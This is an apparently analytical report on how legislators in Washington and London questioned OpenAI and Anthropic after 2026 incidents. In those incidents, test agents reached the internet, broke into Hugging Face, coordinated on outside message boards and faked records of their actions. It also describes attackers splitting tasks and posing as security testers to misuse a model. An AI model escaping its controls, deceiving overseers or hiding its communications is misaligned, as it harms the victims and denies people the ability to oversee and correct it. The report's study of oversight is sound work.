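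A company's lawyers have good reasons to keep its replies to Congress short. On 3 August fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the July break-in at Hugging Face, and The Next Web reported their demand that the company preserve every record. Attorneys general, unlike members of Congress, can sue a company, and so can private groups. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the incident in late September, in a case that OpenAI called "completely without merit". Any new fact in a letter to Congress could be used in a lawsuit, so the safest reply repeats what the company has already published.

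### A request for a briefing

The first committee request after the break-in was bipartisan. In a letter published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of its cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing. They were concerned that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time. They also raised the opposite problem, that safeguards can hinder defenders, as Hugging Face had found.

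The letter from Ogles and Ramirez to OpenAI, dated 31 July, has no numbered questions and no deadline, though the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) says that they wanted the briefing as soon as possible. Briefings are usually private. Company engineers can speak more freely than they would in writing, and legislators can ask follow-up questions, but the public may never learn what anyone said. Neither a reply from OpenAI nor any account of a briefing is public.

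### The House Democrats' questions

On 10 August Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led two much more detailed letters, one to OpenAI with 29 signatories and one to Anthropic with 22. All the signatories, including Ramirez, were House Democrats. Both letters asked for answers by 24 August and for public release of the logs of what the models did. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the Trump administration had said very little in public about the incidents, so the members could not expect to learn much from federal officials.

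The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) sent OpenAI a letter with 23 numbered questions and 33 lettered sub-questions. Some need only a date as an answer, but the office also asked for the models' reasoning during the attack and whether any model had left notes to help later models escape OpenAI's control.

OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August, two days after the deadline. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the report. The report answered much of the questionnaire, as the table shows. The first four answers in the table come from Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, and the rest come from the list of gaps that Casar (2026) sent OpenAI on 2 September.

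| What the members asked | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| When did the agents reach the internet, and then Hugging Face? | They reached the internet on 26 May, and found and used Hugging Face credentials on 10–12 July |
| Did OpenAI identify the breach before or after Hugging Face did? | After. Its security team noticed unusual activity on 19 July and made the connection the next day |
| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model that OpenAI calls IM1, joined by other agents |
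| When did OpenAI first learn that models could get out of a test environment? | A team saw an agent on the internet without permission in late May, but did not understand the implications |
| How often had models reached the internet without permission? | No count |
| Had OpenAI disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, as Reuters reported? | Nothing |
| What risk level had OpenAI given these models, and were the required safeguards in place? | Nothing |
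| How often in the past year had internal models exceeded their permissions, and whom did OpenAI tell? | No count |
| What was the task, and how did OpenAI score it? | A description, but not the actual instructions |
| Had OpenAI told law enforcement or any government agency? | No agency named |

The second row shows that OpenAI's security team did spot the activity, as the company had said, but only three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in.

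OpenAI mostly answered the questions about what happened in this incident, but mostly did not answer those about whether the incident was unusual or whether the company had followed its own rules. For example, it did not answer the question about risk levels. Under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies how dangerous a model is and decides what safeguards it needs. The members asked for the level, the date and the name of whoever made the decision. If OpenAI had followed the policy, the answer would fit on one line, and it is hard to see how it would help an attacker.

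Less reasonably, the members also asked OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would "guarantee" that nothing similar happened again. No developer could honestly make that commitment, but Casar still listed OpenAI's silence on this point among the failures.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, according to Casar's letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the date as 2 September, the day Casar responded.

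The reply referred the members to OpenAI's report, a conference presentation, the technical reports of two other companies, and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that the reply also described changes at OpenAI. The company was making it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests and would monitor their steps more closely, and its engineers were working on ways to shut systems down automatically.

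The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its own report. At that point, people still made the decision. An automatic alert would summon researchers and security engineers, who would pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

OpenAI did not send the logs. It may have come closest to a new admission in a footnote, where it mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not say what they were or how many there were.

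The outside investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on the improvised message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records of their actions, and none alerted a human. Casar complained that the investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agents had been using message boards since May, so much of their activity fell outside that period.

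### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. It also withheld its logs, and Casar (2026) wrote that it had failed to fully answer most of the questions. He was most bothered that Anthropic had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year.

Anthropic's reply seems to have contained something new, in answer to the best question in either letter. Anthropic had argued that its three incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models believed the internet they could see was simulated. The evidence for this belief was apparently the models' written reasoning. The letter to Anthropic, also from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had found that such reasoning often leaves out what is really driving a model's behaviour. It asked whether the company had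 tested the claim in any other way, for example by rerunning the same situations with something changed.

Anthropic answered that it had run follow-up experiments. Casar's response refers to tests of what the models believed and to "resampling", which generally means running a model repeatedly from the same point to see how often it makes the same choice. Anthropic gave very little information about the results, which are the part that matters. Anthropic also wrote that its Mythos 5 model had recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, but had "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". This could support either side, because the model did have a false belief but talked itself into it after noticing the danger.

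Casar's list of complaints was not entirely fair to Anthropic, because it faulted the company for not answering two good questions that differed from those in the August letter. He said he was asking "again" whether anyone had seen odd network traffic before 23 July, and called this question 4 of the August letter, but question 4 had asked whether anyone had warned the company of the risk. He also counted as unanswered a question about what period and which models Anthropic's review of its test runs had covered, which does not appear in the August letter in that form.

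*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, links to both companies' replies, so readers can check his complaints against them. He gave the companies until 15 September to answer in full. Neither has publicly replied to this second round. Two days before Casar wrote, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing the incidents in depth. It had also agreed to an independent review by METR.

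### The senators' letters

In September several senators wrote to OpenAI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote after outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the site to communicate. Blumenthal (2026) asked seven questions, including how OpenAI had failed to notice the posts, which other sites its agents had used, and whether it had restricted the outside investigation. He also asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches. He requested answers by 24 September, but no reply is public.

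Hawley's letter, also dated 9 September, was potentially more serious for OpenAI because he chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had opened an investigation and wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, along with a wide range of documents. He called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its staff knew agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report.

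The requested documents are probably more important than the written answers. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that they included detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. A company can carefully word its explanation of why testing continued, but it has much less control over how emails from that week read.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cyber-security agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This is sensible in principle, since the agencies employ people who can interpret test logs and a senator's office usually doesn't. But Congress would depend on the agencies to report what they found.

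OpenAI responded to both Hawley and Van Hollen with a single statement to ABC News, in which it called the incident "an important moment for AI safety" and said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The company did not say in the statement whether federal agencies would get access, and it referred Hawley to the same report he had accused it of redacting. No formal reply to either senator is public. OpenAI may have sent Hawley documents privately, as companies under investigation often do. Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the day before the answers were due.

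### Do the letters achieve anything?

Congress's questions about disconnected monitoring and notes left for other agents came from Reuters' reporting, and the letters also drew on AISI's account of its own tests. The Next Web therefore exaggerated when it argued in August that every fact Congress was asking about had come from "a blog post from the company that caused it". By September the outside evidence had grown. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* mentions more than ten other websites that OpenAI's agents had used for unauthorised communication.

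The criticism is fairer when applied to the replies. OpenAI sent the House Democrats very little information that wasn't available elsewhere, and Anthropic described experiments but gave no useful results. METR's investigation was a better source of new facts about the incidents in August than the correspondence.

The better defence of the letters is that they put questions on the record, so a company can't later say that nobody asked. On 10 August the House Democrats asked whether OpenAI believed it had identified every unauthorised action by these models, and on what basis. According to Casar, OpenAI's reply did not answer the question. Nine days after that reply, Blumenthal asked about the German website, citing the researchers' suggestion that OpenAI had known about it by June. If the researchers are right, OpenAI left out something it knew when it had a direct opportunity to disclose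 it, which looks considerably worse than leaving it out of a blog post.

Still, a record of evasion is useful only if somebody acts on it. Casar could identify what OpenAI had not answered, set a new deadline and tell the press, but there is no sign that this hurt OpenAI. Hawley could do more with the same list because he was in a position to hold a hearing. A week after Casar complained about the limits on the outside investigators, Hawley made much the same complaint.

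The length of the August letters may also have helped the companies. With so many questions, OpenAI could answer the easier ones, refer to several long reports and reasonably say that it had responded. That would have been harder if the letter had asked only what risk level OpenAI had given the models, on what date, and who had decided.

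## Committee hearings with AI companies

The main advantage of a hearing over a letter is that legislators can immediately repeat a question the company hasn't answered. A company replying to a letter can take weeks and leave out whatever it likes. Committees often lose much of this advantage by inviting too many witnesses for the time they have.

Companies attended the two hearings described here, one in Washington and one in London, by invitation. The European Parliament, which held its own hearings on Mythos, also relies on invitations. The US House and the Commons can try to compel witnesses, but neither did so for these hearings.

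### From invitation to transcript

In the US House, the chair of a committee or subcommittee picks the subject and date of a hearing, and normally gives at least a week's public notice. Members of a Commons committee agree on their inquiries, though the chair usually has the most influence. The subject has to fall within the committee's remit, which is partly why AI-enabled hacking came before a homeland security committee in Washington and a business committee in London.

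The committee writes to the company, sometimes asking for a particular person, and the company decides whom to send. A chief executive can make promises on the company's behalf but may not have read the test logs, while an engineer who knows the logs well can't make such promises. Policy staff know the company's position on legislation and are used to talking to politicians, but they can truthfully say they need to check when asked a technical question.

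Witnesses in the US House file a written statement, usually about two days before the hearing, and summarise it aloud in about five minutes. Lawyers will have reviewed the statement, but members can use it to prepare. Commons committees often start an inquiry with an open call for written evidence.

Each member of a House committee gets five minutes for both questions and answers, so a two-minute answer uses 40% of the member's turn. The rules allow longer rounds, up to an hour in total for each witness, but committees seldom use them. Commons committees have no such limit. Their members meet in private beforehand to divide up the questions, and the chair can let one member press a witness for as long as the panel's scheduled time allows.

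The Commons usually publishes an uncorrected transcript within days. Witnesses have 14 days to send corrections, according to UK Parliament. They can fix misheard words but can't withdraw an answer. The official printed record of a congressional hearing can take months, although the video and written statements are usually online the same day.

### The House hearing of 17 December 2025

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent its request to Amodei the day before Thanksgiving and gave him a week to say whether he would attend. Three Republican chairmen signed it, and three senior Democrats received copies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* reported that the chairmen had also asked two other chief executives to testify. They wanted Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud to explain how cloud providers were adapting to AI-driven attacks. They wanted Eddy Zervigon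 of Quantum Xchange, a quantum-security firm, to explain how attackers might combine AI with quantum technology. When the story appeared, only Quantum Xchange had said its chief executive planned to attend.

Zervigon was the only one of the three invited chief executives who testified. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and Google sent Royal Hansen, a vice-president for security engineering. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had testified to the Senate in July 2023, so he did not object to hearings in general. Graham was arguably better placed to explain how the espionage campaign had worked, but he had less authority to say how much risk Anthropic was willing to accept.

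The committee's letter had already explained why the campaign was hard to detect. The attackers had split it into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a flaw was real, and each looked routine on its own. According to Anthropic, they had also told the model that the work was legitimate security testing. At least one member at the hearing seemed surprised that a request to look for weaknesses had not been enough to raise an alarm. But honest security staff make the same request every day, and a filter that blocked it would block them too, as Hugging Face found the following summer. The pattern across many requests reveals more than any single request, and often only the developer can see it.

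It matters how quickly a developer shares what it has found. Anthropic identified the operation in mid-September 2025. It then spent ten days working out how far the campaign had spread, banning accounts, notifying the organisations affected and coordinating with the authorities. It disclosed the operation publicly on 13 November. Two months is a long time if the same group was also using other companies' models, although publishing too early can tip off the attackers.

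Graham asked for developers and the government to share threat intelligence more closely, and for the government to test new models faster. Hansen argued that defenders could use the same tools to find and repair flaws, if they adopted them. Garbarino was already pushing for more information sharing. The main federal law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share this kind of information had lapsed for six weeks that autumn, and Congress had revived it only until 30 January 2026. So the committee had a practical reason to hear from the companies, besides finding out what had gone wrong.

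But the hearing also covered quantum computing and cloud services, and Anthropic was one of four witnesses. Two subcommittees held it jointly, so more members had five minutes each for questions. The chairmen were worried about foreign attackers misusing a commercial model, whereas the break-ins of 2026 came from the developers' own tests. Committees tend to choose subjects based on the last incident, which is hard to avoid when the companies decide what to disclose.

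### The Commons session of 13 October 2026

On 22 September 2026 Byrne's committee published letters to four companies. The letters were invitations, which the companies could have declined without penalty, but all four sent someone. Koopman (2026) called the letters a summons in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*.

The committee also published some of its possible questions in the notice *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It might ask whether companies should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing, or whether the law should require testing before release. It might also ask whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour, models getting round their safeguards or copying themselves without permission, and signs that human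 control was failing. Another question was what would stop competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards. Three weeks' warning gave the companies time to prepare their answers, but it also made it harder for their representatives to put off a question by saying they would have to check.

The session had three panels of an hour each. The committee's event page, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists eleven witnesses.

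| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project; Aengus Lynch, AI researcher; Steven Adler, Guidelight AI Standards; Geoffrey Irving, Resolution |
| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith, Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI; Owen Larter, Google DeepMind; Rob Sherman, Meta |
| 4pm | Henry de Zoete, AISI; Cat Little, Cabinet Office; Alexandra Jones, Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |

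The companies sent policy staff. One of them, Booth-Smith, is a member of the House of Lords and was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street. These witnesses were reasonable choices for the committee's published questions, which were mostly about what the law should require. They were less suitable for finding out why nobody at OpenAI understood in May the significance of a model having reached the internet.

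An hour is also very short for four companies. If each had spent two minutes on every question, the committee's eleven members would have got through only seven questions between them. A chair can fit in more questions by putting each one to only one or two witnesses, but then the others don't have to commit to an answer.

### The former employees

Kokotajlo told MPs that he had left OpenAI because he no longer believed it would act responsibly in building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything. "I would say that the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high," he said (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He had felt pressure to soften his public statements, and he alleged that OpenAI had stopped publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance inside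 the company to calling its technology "dangerous".

Kokotajlo and Adler both left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo first and Adler late in the year. They could describe how the company used to treat staff who raised concerns, though Adler acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left. They had no inside knowledge of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Their evidence was still useful because a company is unlikely to volunteer that it discourages its researchers from publishing forecasts.

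Former employees take a risk by speaking. British courts can't hold a witness liable for evidence to a parliamentary committee, but an American company could try to sue in an American court. Former employees can also decline an invitation. In September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning called to UK parliament* that the committee had invited Jacob Coxon, who had recently worked at Anthropic. He was not on the list of witnesses for 13 October. It isn't clear why, but someone who had left more recently could have told MPs more about how the companies work now.

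Hearing from the former employees first had a clear advantage, because MPs could ask OpenAI's representative about an allegation he had just heard instead of one from an old newspaper interview. In its account of the session, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee says that it put the former employees' evidence to the companies "immediately". If the companies had gone first, they would have put their general assurances on the record before anyone gave MPs a specific reason to doubt them.

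The order was also somewhat unfair to the companies. City AM published its story about Kokotajlo's evidence at 3.49pm, when the companies still had 11 minutes left. The former employees had no later chance to answer what the companies said about them. A committee with more time could bring one of the former employees back at the end.

### What came out of the other two panels

Byrne said the next day that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe". He did not say which company had taken which side. He was launching a long inquiry, so he had some reason to make the session sound dramatic.

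The companies differed in what they publicly asked for. Amodei had called in September for developers to "pace the frontier", and he later proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. Altman had asked Congress in June to fund testing rather than require approval of models. The word "regulation" covers both compulsory incident reporting and letting a government block a release, and a company could support the first while opposing the second.

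The companies' statements about testing did not persuade the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the present voluntary arrangement was enough. In the report that followed in November, the committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

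According to Byrne, the officials on the last panel conceded that the government had still not decided how or when it would act, which Narayan had left vague in his letter three weeks earlier. This was probably the most useful admission of the afternoon. Since civil servants speak for ministers, the officials were stating the government's position.

It helped that the officials appeared last, after MPs had heard both the warnings and the companies' replies. This made it awkward for the officials to argue that the matter needed more study before anyone could discuss it. But officials can't announce a policy that ministers haven't agreed, so the committee could establish that there was a gap but couldn't fill it at the hearing.

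MI5's director general gave his annual speech on threats to Britain on the same day as the session. The television report *AI giants face UK parliament over safety and regulation* (Smith, 2026) covered both the session and his warning about the misuse of AI.

### After the session

The committee has said that its inquiry will stay open so that it can track commitments and return to unanswered questions. It is calling for written evidence on particular subjects as it goes, instead of issuing one general call at the start. This suits a subject that changes every month, but it also meant that the committee questioned the companies before it had gathered general submissions to check their answers against.

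On 27 November, Byrne asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said Anthropic was still assessing the trade-off.

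Byrne replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic might have good reasons not to publish the material, but argued that this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December, which would address White's objection to competitors reading it.

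His argument is better, as far as it goes. Anthropic could reply that eleven MPs and their staff are more likely to leak than one evaluator under contract, which may well be true. But its real objection would then be that it doesn't trust the committee, which is harder to say in a letter that ends by praising the company's partnership with the UK government.

### Chief executives under oath

In Washington, House Democrats wanted a much more prominent hearing. On 10 August 2026, the same day as the long letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to work with the relevant committees to arrange open hearings "immediately". The 19 signatories wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath, and the public to hear from independent experts. Their reasons included the summer's break-ins and the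 prospect of AI putting millions of Americans out of work.

They had to ask because only committee chairs, who all belong to the majority party, can call hearings. The Speaker doesn't run the committees, but his party's chairs have good reasons to listen to him. House rules let a committee's minority members demand at least one day with witnesses of their own choosing, but only once the committee is holding a hearing. Minority members can also hold an unofficial hearing in a borrowed room, but a chief executive can ignore it with little consequence.

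The oath matters less than the letter implies. Most congressional witnesses don't take one, and knowingly lying in a committee investigation is a crime even without one. An oath adds publicity from photographs of executives being sworn in, and the possibility of a perjury charge, which prosecutors rarely bring.

The best-known photograph of executives at a congressional hearing dates from April 1994, when the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them but never charged any of them with perjury. Their testimony still did lasting damage to the industry's credibility because internal company documents contradicted it. Henry Waxman, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, lost his chairmanship the following January, after Republicans won the House.

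Neither Johnson nor any House committee appears to have arranged the hearing Casar requested. The closest equivalent was Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September, which went ahead without Altman. Hawley is a Republican, so concern about these incidents is not confined to one party. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and whoever leads the committees after that will decide whether to take up the request.

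### Evidence that investigations have effects

The strongest evidence concerns American presidents. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler's article *Investigating the President* (2014) compares presidents' approval ratings with a record of more than 3,500 investigative hearings into the executive branch between 1953 and 2006. It reports that approval fell when Congress investigated more. Twenty extra days of hearings in a month was associated with a drop of about 2.5 percentage points.

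One objection is that Congress may investigate presidents who are already in trouble. Kriner and Schickler controlled for the economy and other influences on approval, but statistical controls can't fully rule this out. So they also ran a survey experiment in which some people read allegations of misconduct from a congressional committee and others read identical allegations with no mention of Congress. The committee's version reduced support for the president more. In a later book, also called *Investigating the President* (2016), they extended the record back to 1898 and argued that investigations also change policy, partly because presidents make concessions to end them.

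Some of this probably applies to companies too. If an allegation is more persuasive when a committee makes it, that could be true of allegations against OpenAI as well as those against a president. MPs who repeated Kokotajlo's claims to the companies may have given the claims more weight than they had in his interviews.

The numbers apply much less well to AI developers. An effect of 2.5 points for twenty days is about an eighth of a point per day, and the hearings described here lasted a day or less. Presidents also depend on public approval in a way that AI developers don't. A president with poor ratings has trouble passing laws and may lose his party seats, and the opposition party has strong reason to keep the investigation going. A developer mainly needs customers, investors and staff. Customers unhappy with OpenAI's security could switch to Anthropic or Meta, but those companies' models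 had also broken into other organisations.

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton's *Selective Influence* (2011) studied seven select committees of the British House of Commons from 1997 to 2010. It found that the government accepted about 40% of their recommendations and implemented a similar share. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for large ones. Some of the ministers and officials interviewed said they prepared policies more carefully because a committee might ask about them later. That effect is hard to measure. An AI company might also take more care, but only if it expected the committee to call it back.

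These studies count government actions, so they provide little evidence about how private companies respond. The case of BHS, a British department-store chain, is a closer comparison. Sir Philip Green sold the chain for £1 a year before it collapsed in 2016 with a large pension deficit. Two Commons committees questioned him for nearly six hours and published a scathing report, and MPs later voted for him to lose his knighthood. In February 2017 he agreed to pay up to £363 million into the pension scheme.

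The Pensions Regulator shares the credit for that money, because it had legal powers to make Green pay and had begun enforcement action against him a few months earlier. The hearings probably made it more embarrassing for him to fight and harder for the regulator to settle cheaply. Byrne's committee can also embarrass companies in public, but AISI can't fine anyone.

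## Summonses, subpoenas and contempt

A summons or subpoena is a formal order to appear before a legislature or hand over documents. Someone who defies it may be in contempt, the offence of obstructing a legislature. Congress, the House of Commons and the European Parliament nearly always begin with an invitation, but their powers over someone who refuses differ greatly.

To compare them, suppose a developer's model breaks into another company's systems during a test. A committee asks for the incident logs, and the developer declines because they contain trade secrets and might help attackers. The developer has offices and senior staff in Washington, London and Brussels, so it can't avoid an order simply by being abroad.

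| | US Congress | House of Commons | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal order for the logs | Subpoena from a chair, or by committee vote | Order from the committee | None that binds a company |
| If the developer ignores it | The House or Senate votes to refer the case for prosecution, or to sue | The Privileges Committee investigates and the House votes | Parliament can withdraw the developer's access badges |
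| Worst realistic result | Prison for an executive, or daily fines from a judge | A formal reprimand | Lobbyists lose easy entry to the building |

### Who can sign a congressional subpoena

Both chambers of Congress let their committees subpoena witnesses and documents, and the committees' own rules mostly determine who can authorise a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026) shows that most House committees let the chair authorise one alone, though many require the chair to consult or notify the senior minority member. Senate committees usually require the chair to get the senior minority member's agreement. Most committees can also authorise a subpoena by majority vote.

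The House Homeland Security Committee, which asked OpenAI for a briefing in July 2026, lets the chair of the full committee issue subpoenas. Garbarino, the chair, would have to notify the senior Democrat first but wouldn't need the Democrat's consent. Ogles, who signed the request to OpenAI, chairs only a subcommittee, so he would have needed Garbarino to issue a subpoena or members to vote for one. If the senior Democrat or the committee agrees, the subpoena can forbid the recipient to reveal what the committee wants. That could be useful for incident logs, which might describe unrepaired flaws.

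### What counts as a legislative purpose

The US Constitution doesn't mention subpoenas, but the Supreme Court treats the power to demand information as part of the power to make laws. A subpoena must therefore serve a legislative purpose. The Court once read this power narrowly. Justia's *Congressional Investigations* cites *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881), which held that the House lacked the power to investigate a bankrupt firm's debts to the government while a federal court was handling the bankruptcy.

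In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court took a much broader view of Congress's power to investigate. The Senate was investigating why a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute corruption. His brother Mally, an Ohio banker, ignored two subpoenas, and the Senate sent an officer named McGrain to arrest him. The Court upheld the Senate's power to do this, even though the Senate had no bill in mind, because Congress could have legislated on the subject and the information might have helped it do so.

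A developer would struggle to argue that its logs fail this test, since members of Congress have introduced bills on AI testing and incident reporting. It would also struggle to get a judge to cancel the subpoena in advance. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed the bank records of a group that ran coffee houses for anti-war soldiers, and the group sued. The Supreme Court accepted that some inquiries lead nowhere, but held that the constitutional protection for legislators' speech and debate barred the suit. A company that objects to a subpoena therefore usually has to refuse it and risk contempt before it can argue its case. The subcommittee in *Eastland* subpoenaed the bank rather than the group, and a committee could similarly subpoena a developer's cloud provider or an outside testing firm like Irregular.

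*Watkins v. United States* (1957) protects witnesses a little more. John Watkins, a labour organiser, answered questions from the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the subject of the inquiry had not "been made to appear with undisputable clarity", so he could not tell which questions he had to answer (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2019). The judgment also described Congress's investigative power as broad, in a passage that Garvey (2021), a legal specialist at the Congressional Research Service, quoted to a House committee. A committee seeking AI logs should therefore write down what it is investigating and why it needs those particular records.

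The most recent of these cases, *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), concerned House subpoenas for a sitting president's financial records. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose, then set a stricter test for a president's personal papers because Congress and the president are rival branches of government. A developer can't invoke that stricter test. But the Court also said Congress may not use subpoenas for law enforcement, so a developer could argue that the committee only wants to prove the developer broke the law. That argument would probably fail if the committee were also considering legislation.

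Trade secrecy isn't a legal ground for withholding documents from Congress, though committees often negotiate over it. A company also can't refuse to hand over records because they might incriminate it, although its employees can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them.

### Prosecuting a refusal

If the developer still refuses, the committee can start a criminal case under the law on contempt of Congress, which dates from 1857. The U.S. Code's *Refusal of witness to testify or produce papers* (2024) sets the penalty for someone who "willfully" defies a summons at one to twelve months in jail and a fine of $100 to $1,000. A later sentencing law allows fines of up to $100,000 for an individual.

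The committee reports the refusal to the full House or Senate, which by custom votes on it. The presiding officer then sends the case to a federal prosecutor, "whose duty it shall be" to put it before a grand jury. The Justice Department has long maintained that it can decline to do so despite that wording. Four times between 2008 and 2019, the House held a current or former executive official in contempt, and the department took none of the cases to a grand jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas*.

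Private citizens are easier to prosecute, but politics can affect their cases too. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, served four months in prison for defying the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. He argued that he had not "willfully" broken the law because he had relied on his lawyer's advice, according to NPR's *Supreme Court clears the way for Bannon contempt case to be dismissed* (2026). By April 2026, Bannon had served his sentence, Trump was president again, and the Justice Department wanted to drop the case. JURIST's *US Supreme Court vacates Bannon contempt ruling, remands for DOJ dismissal* reported that the Supreme Court set aside the ruling upholding Bannon's conviction and sent the case back so that a lower court could consider the department's request.

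The threat of contempt can still persuade witnesses to testify. In February 2026 Bill and Hillary Clinton agreed to answer questions in a House inquiry into the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer Announces the Clintons Caved, Will Appear for Depositions* says that they had defied subpoenas for six months and gave way once contempt proceedings began. James Comer, the committee's Republican chairman, kept pressing for criminal charges even after their lawyers offered to have them testify, according to Fortune's *Clintons agree to testify in House Epstein probe* (2026). The threat was probably stronger because the Justice Department answered to a president of Comer's own party.

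A more basic problem with prosecution is that it punishes the refusal to hand over the incident logs but doesn't obtain them, so a chief executive could go to prison while the logs were still withheld.

### Suing for the documents

A civil suit is more useful because a judge can order the developer to hand over the logs. If the developer disobeys, it is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it every day until it complies.

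Under *28 USC 1365*, the Senate can sue to enforce subpoenas to "any natural person" and to bodies acting under state law. The statute doesn't name private companies, so a careful Senate committee would address its subpoena to the developer's chief executive. The House has no equivalent statute, but it can vote to let a committee sue, and federal judges have accepted this.

The best precedent involves Backpage, a website for classified advertisements. In 2015 the Senate's main investigative subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage's chief executive, Carl Ferrer, for documents on how the site screened adverts for sex trafficking. He refused to hand them over. According to Point of Order's *Senate Enforcement Action against Backpage CEO* (2016), the committee then had to report a contempt resolution to the full Senate, which had to direct its own lawyers to sue. The Senate did so by 96 votes to 0 in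 March 2016, and a judge ordered Ferrer to comply that August. In January 2017 the subcommittee published a report that used Backpage's internal records to show that the company had edited adverts to hide signs of crime.

A similar case over AI logs might also take more than a year from subpoena to report. By then the developer would have replaced the model, though investigators could still use the logs to see what it had done and when someone could have noticed. Delay would help the developer more in the House than in the Senate, because House subpoenas expire at the end of each two-year Congress. A developer that received one late in 2026 might wait for it to expire in January.

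Congress also has an older power to arrest a witness itself, as the Senate did in *McGrain*, but neither chamber has used it since the 1930s. In a dispute over log files, the committee and the developer are much more likely to agree that the developer will supply redacted logs or let the committee's staff read the full ones in a secure room.

### Nvidia and the Commerce Secretary

The Senate Banking Committee's inquiry into Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is the best current example of what changes when a majority in Congress is willing to use its powers, even though it concerns chip exports to China and not hacking or incident logs.

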